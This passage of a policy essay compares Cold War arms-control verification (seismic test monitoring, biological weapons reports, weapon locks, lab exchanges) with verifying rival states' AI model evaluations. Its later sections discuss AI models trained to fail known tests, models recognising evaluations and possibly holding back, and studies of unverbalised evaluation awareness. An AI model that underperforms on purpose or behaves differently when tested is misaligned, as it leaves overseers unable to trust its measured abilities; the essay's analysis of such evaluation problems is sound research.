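| | Crushed cable | Distant seismic readings |
|---|---|---|
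| Position | About ten metres from the bomb | Up to thousands of kilometres away |
| Stated uncertainty | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 2 without calibration |
| Important source of error | A one-metre mistake in distance can shift the result by 50 kilotons | Rock under the test site |
| Can reveal a secret test | No | Yes |

An uncertainty factor of 2 means that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, so a government could not count on the error to hide cheating. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that measurements made with the cable would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic readings.

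The two governments compared the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva in 1987 to plan a solution, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both teams measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The results in Nevada embarrassed the Americans. Their cables reportedly gave yields of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, for an explosion that American officials said was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. Given the cable's stated uncertainty, its readings didn't prove a violation, and neither did many American readings of Soviet tests. In a September statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1988), the US government said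 that the experiments had shown the cable worked and that the Soviets should now accept its routine use.

Some American officials may have liked the cable partly because it couldn't detect secret tests and so couldn't help police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote that people in the government hoped to delay such a ban by spending time on monitoring methods irrelevant to it. The government also kept the calibration data from outside scientists by refusing to publish the yields of the Soviet explosion in the joint experiment and of five earlier tests, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed to their release.

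In 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols with on-site measurement, and they ratified the treaty on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists exchanges of data and seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the ratified treaty.

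The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Its monitoring network is already operating and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Each member state judges suspicious events for itself from the network's data, so it does not have to trust another government's report.

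### Whether methods or politics opened the test sites

The order of events suggests that political change mattered more than agreed methods. Experts agreed in 1958 on monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union, but Americans didn't set up their first ones there until 1986, 16 months after Gorbachev came to power. The scientist Velikhov also belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust", which wanted to end the nuclear arms race, according to von Hippel (2013), an American physicist who worked on the project.

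Participants from both countries give Gorbachev much of the credit. Two Americans and a former head of the Soviet Space Research Institute write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) that Gorbachev's policies made huge cuts in nuclear weapons possible, and that scientists helped bring them about.

Other accounts give the scientists more credit. In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, the Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) argue that stalled negotiations began to move partly because the charge of Soviet violations turned out to be mistaken. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits Cochran, Velikhov and their colleagues with proposing the joint experiment, which the US government called an American initiative. Evangelista's *Unarmed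 Forces* argues that international networks of scientists and activists influenced Soviet arms policy. Many observers consider that influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War.

Soviet leaders were willing to accept a foreign seismic station even before Gorbachev. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, American negotiators proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and Leonid Brezhnev's government accepted within months. The United States then decided it could not supply the equipment because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to further limits was American unwillingness to stop testing. Both had a stake in the argument, since Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for a university consortium that installed seismic stations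 in the Soviet Union.

Agreed methods probably mattered most once governments wanted a treaty. They saved time in 1994, when negotiators could adopt a monitoring system that the Group of Scientific Experts was already preparing to try out. They mattered much less in 1986, when American seismologists chose their own instruments and needed Soviet permission more than a common data format. This history supports sharing methods to prepare for inspection, but gives little reason to expect that sharing them will lead a reluctant government to accept inspection.

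### An explosion and a closed AI model

AI evaluations also need calibration, because a model's score depends on the token limit and the tools, much as a seismic magnitude depends on the rock. A joint run on a downloadable model could serve the same purpose as the 1988 explosions. But the Alaskan test showed that a formula derived in one place can fail badly in another. Testers who agree about a downloadable model might still underestimate a secret one that needs different tools to perform well.

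A quarrel like the one in 1959 could also arise over AI evaluations. If the two governments agreed on a threshold score, their experts would have reason to argue over which runs to count and how much elicitation is fair. An agreement reached before any important model is near the threshold may break down when one gets there.

The comparison fails on the most important point, because a government cannot keep a large underground explosion from shaking the ground abroad. The United States paid for a large group of seismometers in Norway to record Soviet tests. Researchers later checked its recordings against American and Soviet records and found that it had registered every test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Scientists also run many stations to study earthquakes, and van der Vink compared these to a global "neighborhood watch" in a 1996 release from the US National Science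 Foundation.

Unlike a nuclear test, a closed AI model running in a data centre sends out no signal that anyone abroad could use to measure what it can do. Once a company releases a model, foreign testers can examine it, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, but by then it may have been in secret use for months. Better seismic methods immediately helped each government learn more from signals it was already receiving, whereas a government can't use a better AI test to measure a rival's model until it has access to that model.

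Cheating is also easier with AI, because a developer can train a model to fail a known test. A government trying to muffle a nuclear explosion would have to dig an enormous cavern in secret, and it could not change how rock carries seismic waves. American seismologists could detect Soviet tests without trusting anything the Soviet government said about them.

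## Exchanges that brought no verification: biological weapons, weapon locks and laboratory visits

A laboratory growing dangerous microbes produces no signal comparable to the tremor from an underground nuclear test, so outsiders depend much more on what the government chooses to tell them. In this respect, closed AI models are more like biological weapons than nuclear explosions.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use (United Nations, 2025). It has no inspectors, and its members instead set up a system of annual reports. This system is the sceptics' strongest historical case against expecting trust to grow from an exchange that nobody can check.

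### Biological weapons reports that nobody could check

Members agreed on the reports in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The first forms, drawn up in 1987, covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between researchers. In 1991 members added forms on biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories.

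The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, and it filed reports from the first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes set up in the 1970s that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

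The Soviet Union disclosed none of this in its reports. A laboratory's address, floor area and list of microbes can look much the same whether it studies plague to make a vaccine or a weapon. A government could therefore fill in much of the form truthfully and still conceal the purpose of the work.

Meetings between scientists didn't expose the deception either. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented this explanation, with autopsy photographs, to American specialists, some of whom found it plausible. The true cause was a leak from a military laboratory. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped arrange the tour, published a study with colleagues showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

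Sheehan expects conversation to reveal competence, and the Soviet doctors did understand anthrax, but their competence made a false account more persuasive. Their listeners could not visit the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The experts learned more in a few days inside the buildings than four years of reports had revealed. At one site, a scientist let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow.

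In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia reported on the new form for past programmes that offensive work had run from 1946 until March 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. American and British officials considered the account badly incomplete.

That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit biological sites, beginning with civilian ones. American and British experts went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited Western sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s before any such visit took place. Kelly, in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), mainly blamed Russia's unwillingness to account for the Soviet programme. Russia's main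 military biological institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

An incomplete report doesn't prove bad intentions, however. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant capable of producing germs, to learn what an enemy could do. The US government considered the projects defensive and had left them out of its annual reports. A rival that discovered the omission could easily have concluded that the projects were offensive, which the US government would have disputed.

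The Soviet case is evidence against free sharing in general, but it applies only partly to AI test methods, which contain no claims about secret models. If the two governments later added reports such as "our model failed this test", those reports would have the same weakness as the Soviet ones.

### Forty years of reports and still no inspectors

Daniel Feakes, the head of the treaty's small support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that participation had improved (United Nations, 2025). A record 113 states filed reports in 2024, and 102 had already done so by mid-August 2025. The treaty has 189 members, according to CBW Events' eyewitness account *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Thirty-five members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

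Few officials regularly read other countries' reports. In a poll of about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, 7% said they looked at them regularly, 34% sometimes, and 59% hardly ever or never. Preparing the reports is part of these officials' job, so other officials probably read even fewer. About 65% of the 2025 reports were open only to other governments, which limits how far independent researchers can fill the gap.

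*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, drew on interviews with 53 diplomats and other experts in 2023 and early 2024, and concluded that the reports had made no meaningful difference to confidence that states were complying. It blamed low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a shortage of analysis, since the treaty has no body responsible for compiling or comparing the reports. Members also disagree about whether they have to file. Without somebody to run and compare the tests, documents exchanged on AI test methods could go unread too.

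The reports still have uses. CBW Events points out that filling in the forms makes ministries talk to each other and helps a government learn what its own laboratories are doing. American and Chinese officials might benefit similarly from describing their AI tests, especially where several agencies test models separately. Feakes cautioned that the reports were never meant for judging compliance, so it would be unfair to call them a failed inspection system. But they have done little to reduce suspicion, the more modest purpose members gave them in 1986.

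Talks on a binding protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Bush administration argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Both objections fit Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare.

Members reopened the subject in 2022 by creating a working group with verification on its agenda, but progress has been slow. The treaty's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 held no substantive discussions (CBW Events, 2025), and the December 2025 meeting could not adopt a programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). CBW Events (2025) reported from the meeting that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke about the deadlock explicitly supported Russia's position.

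By February 2026 the members agreed they should set up another working group on compliance and verification, but not on what it should examine. The United States wanted it to focus on the bans on making and keeping weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some of them wanted to include the treaty's promises of scientific cooperation, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The members also disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures.

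At the August session, delegates settled the text on confidence-building and almost all of the list of verification topics. They had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the whole draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and any member can withdraw its agreement to the settled parts if the whole fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States withheld agreement on several points in August. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

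Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange reports forty years ago and are still discussing what inspectors might be allowed to check. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that only five negotiating days remained after the August session, and the last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if that session succeeded completely, it would only send recommendations to a conference in 2027, which could then start more talks about verification.

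### A lock that made the rival's weapons safer

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working unless the user enters a code held by higher authority. American engineers developed it around 1960, after members of Congress visiting Europe saw how easily allied forces could get to the American weapons stationed with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

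The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the American locks in a conference speech in Michigan, partly for the benefit of Soviet readers. Bucknall and colleagues say that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They explain that both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapon details.

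The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether rivals can share nuclear safety technology depends on how complicated it is, as well as on whether their governments are willing. Early locks on nuclear weapons were add-on devices, and a competent engineer who had heard the idea could work out the rest. Later locks were built deep into the warhead. To help a rival make one, American scientists would have had to pass on know-how that is hard to write down, without revealing how the warhead worked. Ding argues that scientists can do this only if they already have close relationships with their counterparts.

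In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists, some of whom had met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, cooperated extensively on the security of Russia's nuclear weapons and materials. Chinese scientists also showed interest in American weapon locks that decade, but the United States refused to share them. These cases suggest that a demanding exchange needs trust between scientists from the start. That counts against the hope that exchanging AI methods will create such trust, though the Russian case suggests that one joint project can prepare the way for another.

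AI test methods include both kinds of knowledge. A general description of a cyber test is like the early lock, because the other side can build its own version from an outline. Skilled elicitation is more like the later locks, because it depends on experience with prompts, tools and particular models. Rivals could probably exchange outlines now, but they would struggle to exchange the elicitation skill needed for reliable results.

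The Soviet Union eventually fitted its own locks. It's hard to know how much the American information contributed, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. No agreement required the locks, and American inspectors never checked them. If the aim was to build trust in Soviet intentions or reports, the exchange achieved very little.

But the United States had another aim, which was to make an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely. If American officials had put the chance of such a launch at 1% over ten years and thought that locks would halve it, they would have expected sharing the idea to cut the risk by half a percentage point, provided the Soviets used it. That benefit would have been the same whether the officials thought there was a 10% or a 90% chance that Soviet leaders were trustworthy, because even an exploitative government doesn't want its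 own officers to start a war without permission.

An exchange that helps a rival prevent something both sides fear should therefore not be judged by whether it builds trust. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" rests on the same reasoning, which applies only to tests for dangers the rival also wants to avoid, such as losing control of its own models. It does not cover tests of how well a model can attack foreign networks, because an exploitative government may want a high score.

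Sharing safety technology can also create a risk that this calculation omits. A government with reliable locks may feel safe enough to spread its weapons among more units or keep them ready to fire. Some American specialists raised this worry when the United States considered helping Pakistan after 2001. Similarly, a government that trusted its AI tests more might release powerful models sooner, including models it would use against its rival. Whether the exchange makes that government less dangerous to its rival then depends on how much extra risk the government takes.

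Pakistani officials feared instead that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable Pakistan's weapons, and they preferred to make their own. Sharing only the idea for a lock avoids this problem, because the recipient builds and controls the device. A written description of an AI test has the same advantage over ready-made testing software, which a suspicious government would have to search for hidden code before running it on a secret model.

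### American scientists in China's weapons laboratories

Scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began visiting each other in the years after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. In 1994 the visits became an organised programme between the American laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

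The scientists worked on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, control exports and monitor a ban on nuclear tests. In 1998, at a civilian institute in Beijing, they jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting and measuring nuclear material. They did not open China's stocks to American measurement, and officially neither side discussed its warhead designs. The programme was close to an exchange of methodology without findings, though it also included some shared hardware.

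The laboratory visits ended amid accusations of espionage. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, published the declassified version of the Cox Report, which alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced on American submarines. The report also described scientific visits and exchanges as opportunities for Chinese intelligence to collect secrets. The Chinese government called the charges fabrications.

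The best-known evidence is a Chinese document containing details of the W-88 warhead, which an informant gave to American intelligence in 1995. The document was dated 1988, six years before the laboratory programme began, so the organised exchanges are an unlikely source. The details could in principle have come from earlier visits, but also from many other contacts.

An American intelligence assessment in April 1999 concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The assessment also listed contacts with scientists, conferences, publications and China's own research as sources, but could not determine how much each had contributed. Later that year, scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and for conclusions that went beyond its evidence. There is therefore good evidence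 that China spied, but not that the laboratory programme gave away warhead designs.

The criminal case did not settle the matter either. Investigators had suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of passing on W-88 secrets, and he spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, the other 58 counts were dropped, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him.

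By then the exchanges had stopped. Congress restricted laboratory visits by people from countries it considered sensitive. China had its own reason to withdraw. American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States called a mistake, and China suspended official arms control talks. Some cooperation on nuclear security resumed in the following decade. Experts from the two countries have also met several times since 2018 in an unofficial "track II" dialogue, which Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, presents as a way to keep cooperating while official channels are closed. None of these contacts has led to an inspection of either country's weapons.

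Technical exchange can lower trust even when nobody misuses it. Suppose analysts see a sudden advance in a rival's weapons. If the two states' scientists have little contact, the analysts might put the chance that the rival made the advance itself at 80% and the chance that it stole the idea at 20%. If an exchange programme then doubles the opportunities for theft and nothing else changes, their estimate of theft rises to 33%, even though they have seen no new evidence of spying.

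AI officials could face the same problem. If a Chinese model suddenly did much better at cyberattacks a few months after American testers had described their methods, opponents would probably blame the exchange. The American testers might be unable to show otherwise without revealing secret results. A written record of exactly what each side handed over would help them, and it would be easier to keep if the two sides exchanged documents than if they relied on long visits and informal conversations.

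The Cox committee began by investigating American companies that had allegedly helped China with rockets, and relations were already worsening for other reasons, so the laboratory programme can't be said to have caused the distrust of 1999. But it gave critics a convenient target, and the friendships among its scientists could not protect it. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seem adequate while a technology isn't sensitive may stop being adequate once its security risks become clearer. In a few years, descriptions of AI tests that look harmless today could be judged as harshly as the laboratory programme was.

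### Cost, access and political will

The three exchanges lacked different things.

| Exchange | What the other side could check | What stood in the way of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons reports | Nothing at first, then some civilian sites | Access to military laboratories, and the will to grant it |
| Weapon locks | Nothing | Neither government was asking for it |
| Laboratory visits | Shared equipment, but not weapons or secret stocks | No agreement to verify, and too little political support |

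Greater effort or risk alone would not have made any of these exchanges build trust. The Soviet Union's huge staff could have filed false biological weapons reports even if the reports had been ten times longer. Access to its military laboratories would have hurt a cheating state more than an honest one, as a costly signal must, but Russia refused to grant it even after admitting that the programme had existed. The laboratory programme in China demanded more than a swap of documents, since it took years of work and exposed both sides to spying, but neither government had to give up anything that an exploitative state would especially value.

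Political will explains much of the rest, but it is easy to cite after the event and doesn't help predict whether the next exchange will succeed. A more useful sign is whether a government will accept a specific check that it could refuse. Yeltsin's government accepted visits to civilian sites but refused them at military ones, which showed the other two governments where its cooperation ended. The exchange of weapon locks involved no such choice, so the United States learned nothing comparable from it about Soviet intentions.

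These cases can't show how often technical exchanges fail, because all of them are already known to have produced no verification. The opposite bias is more common in writing about AI. Bucknall and colleagues use examples such as weapon locks, Open Skies flights, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project to illustrate why rivals cooperate. These examples are suitable for explaining cooperation that happened, but they leave out attempts that never led to cooperation.

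Published histories can make technical exchanges look more successful than they were, because successful projects leave treaties, anniversaries and proud participants, while a meeting that led to nothing may leave only a file in a closed archive. Suppose rivals began 40 exchanges and 10 led to verification. If historians wrote about 9 of the 10 successes but only 6 of the 30 failures, a reader would find 15 cases and conclude that 60% had succeeded, when the true figure was 25%. Large scandals do get written about, so the famous failures, such as the Soviet biological reports, may be much worse than the typical one.

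A fairer estimate would start from a list of every exchange that rivals began in a given period, however each one ended. It would also need cases in which rivals reached verification without an earlier exchange, to show whether exchanges make a difference. Even then, it would count some failures as successes, because false reports can go undetected. Outsiders know that the Soviet biological reports were false largely because insiders defected and the government that filed them collapsed.

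## What a shared test reveals about an AI model the other side cannot examine

The Soviet biological reports were false, but an honest report about an AI model can mislead too. A rival can learn what a model can do from a reported score only if the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, the testers ran it on the model in question, they brought out the model's full ability, and they reported the result honestly.

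Sharing a method can help make the test sound, but it can't ensure the other three conditions are met, because the other side can't see whether the testers followed the method.

### Nine ways to score 12%

Suppose two rival states agree to test their AI models on the same 100 cyberattack tasks, and one later reports that its best model solved 12% of them. Each of the situations below would produce that report. The figures for real ability are invented.

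| What happened | What the best model can really solve | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The testers did everything properly | 12% | None |
| Faults in the test environment blocked many tasks | 30% | Sound test |
| The developer had trained the model on the tasks | 5% of new tasks | Sound test |
| The testers used an older model | 55% | Right model |
| The token limit was too low | 35% | Full strength |
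| The model's safeguards refused many tasks | 40% | Full strength |
| The model recognised the test and held back | Unknown | Full strength |
| The testers ran the test five times and reported the worst result | 20% | Honest report |
| Officials changed the number | 60% | Honest report |

Most of these situations make the model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake for a rival deciding how well to defend its networks. But a model trained on the tasks looks stronger than it is, and a state that wants to deter an attack might exaggerate its model's score, so the rival can't treat 12% even as a minimum.

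Several of the failures could be accidental or deliberate. Testers may set a low token limit because they don't know better or because they want a low score, and the report looks the same either way.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time. If the test were certain to be sound, this would rise only to 51%. The real chances are unknown for rival states, but allied governments and competing companies have measured some of what goes wrong.

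### Allied institutes with different answers

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers carried out the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how their results differed even though all three teams tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download.

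One test consisted of school mathematics problems. Each team gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

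Output logs record what a model did, so they count as findings. Two rivals that shared only a description of the method could have gotten results more than six percentage points apart without learning why.

In a reading test, the scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had spent more time improving its prompts and, unlike the other two, had the model reason step by step.

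The American team also found that Llama did better in English than in any of the other 13 languages it tried. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. American and Chinese testers would also have trouble comparing results across languages, since a translated task may be harder or easier than the original.

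Part of the third and largest exercise used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other models acted as judges, and people checked their decisions. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the people. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* suggests that human and automated scores may differ because evaluators hold different opinions about a task and its context.

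In the other part, British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode, first with common settings and then with varied ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% when testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model was much less sensitive. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the Americans had used for their high reading score, slightly lowered both models' results on Intercode. An agreed setting can therefore put one side's model at a disadvantage.

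The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. At the same rates, between 11 and 35 of the 88 failures in the imaginary 12% report would involve such a fault. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and UK AISI thought that more capable models could probably have worked around the faults.

In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A rival who received the task could have spotted the error by reading the instructions. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, and in the case the testers examined, the model couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The testers' computer setup was probably at fault. A rival running the same task elsewhere might have had no trouble, and would not have known that the other side's version was broken.

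By February 2026, the network's members had agreed that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what evaluators should share and what they should withhold among the unsettled questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Even an ally would then be unable to repeat a test of attack tasks exactly.

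### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

In the summer of 2025, the competing American companies OpenAI and Anthropic went further. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and flattery of users among the subjects tested.

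OpenAI (2025) warned that it had not aimed for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. One test measured how well models resist being tricked into giving harmful answers. It used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and a program graded the replies. Anthropic's Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's two reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. It often marked a reply as a failure when the model had declined tactfully instead of refusing outright, and it made this mistake more often with Claude's replies.

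The grader would have seemed sound from a written description. OpenAI found the bias only by reading answers from another company's models, and a state that received a method without results could not do that.

Another test used conversations in which people had managed to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. OpenAI replayed these conversations to Claude, which did very well, but pointed out that Claude might have weaknesses they didn't test. A test that American officials developed by attacking American models could similarly miss a Chinese model's weaknesses or dangerous capabilities.

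Both companies chose to take part, and both gained from finding faults in their models. Rival governments would have more to hide.

### How effort changes a score

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares scores at the usual token limits with scores at much higher limits. For the six models in its main experiment, the average gains varied widely by subject.

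| Test | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Computer terminal tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

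Effort matters for cyberattack tasks too. On 71 of them, all ten models tested were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve. If the imaginary state had used a smaller budget, and its tasks behaved like the British ones, its 12% result might have been about 20% with a larger one. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

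UK AISI also estimated how long a task a leading model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A government might ignore a rival's model if it saw only the first figure, but worry a great deal if it saw the second.

In the third joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Testers who agreed on a limit based on that result would have set it too low for newer models, which make better use of large token budgets. Rivals would have to keep revising a shared method, and they could disagree over each revision.

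Tokens are only one kind of effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, cites work by the testing organisation METR in which elicitation made more difference on certain tasks than moving from one version of a model to another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a software engineering example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

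UK AISI recommends reporting how a score changes as the token limit rises. For the 12% report, a curve still climbing at the highest limit would be a sign to the rival that the model could do more. But a state that wants to keep its findings secret is unlikely to share a curve, because it reveals more than a single number.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of three American companies, the newest did best.

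These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because the researchers asked the models directly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in roughly 9% of the records from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare but warned that models may notice a test without mentioning it.

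British results for two versions of Claude support that warning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, when asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Testers who relied on those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

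A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and none of these figures measures how much recognition would change a cyberattack score. The model might hold back, do its best as usual, or use its knowledge of the test to score higher than its ability warrants. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's internal workings, but this requires access that a rival would not have.

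A shared procedure for measuring recognition might not transfer between countries either. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked very well on one model could be little better than chance on another. They chose the best questions separately for each model, which requires running that model.

### Which model, and whose numbers

A model's name doesn't always identify which version the testers ran. Anthropic gave Britain's institute two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the second completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the first, and solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model. With only ten attempts each, the difference in completions could be luck, but the industrial attack was a new ability.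 A rival who heard only that "Mythos Preview" completed three attempts in ten would have underestimated the newer version.

An accurate report can also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI published its results with Anthropic at the end of August 2025, it had already released GPT-5, which the exercise did not include.

Friendly exercises offer little evidence about lying, because the institutes' teams worked mostly with models that others could download and had little to gain from a false score. Companies' claims about their own models offer somewhat better evidence. DeepSeek's published scores put its V4 model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran its own tests, some of them secret, and placed V4 level with an American model released eight months earlier. This doesn't show that DeepSeek lied, since a company can report accurate scores from tests chosen because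 its model does well on them.

DeepSeek had a commercial reason to look strong. A government reporting how well its model can attack networks may prefer to look weak, so a rival can't assume that all reports err in the same direction.

### What a rival can still learn

A supporter of sharing can still argue that a method is informative even if the scores are not. Sheehan expects talks to show which risks the other side has thought about seriously, and a test method can show this too. OpenAI's staff said they had learned from the topics Anthropic chose to test, which included whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

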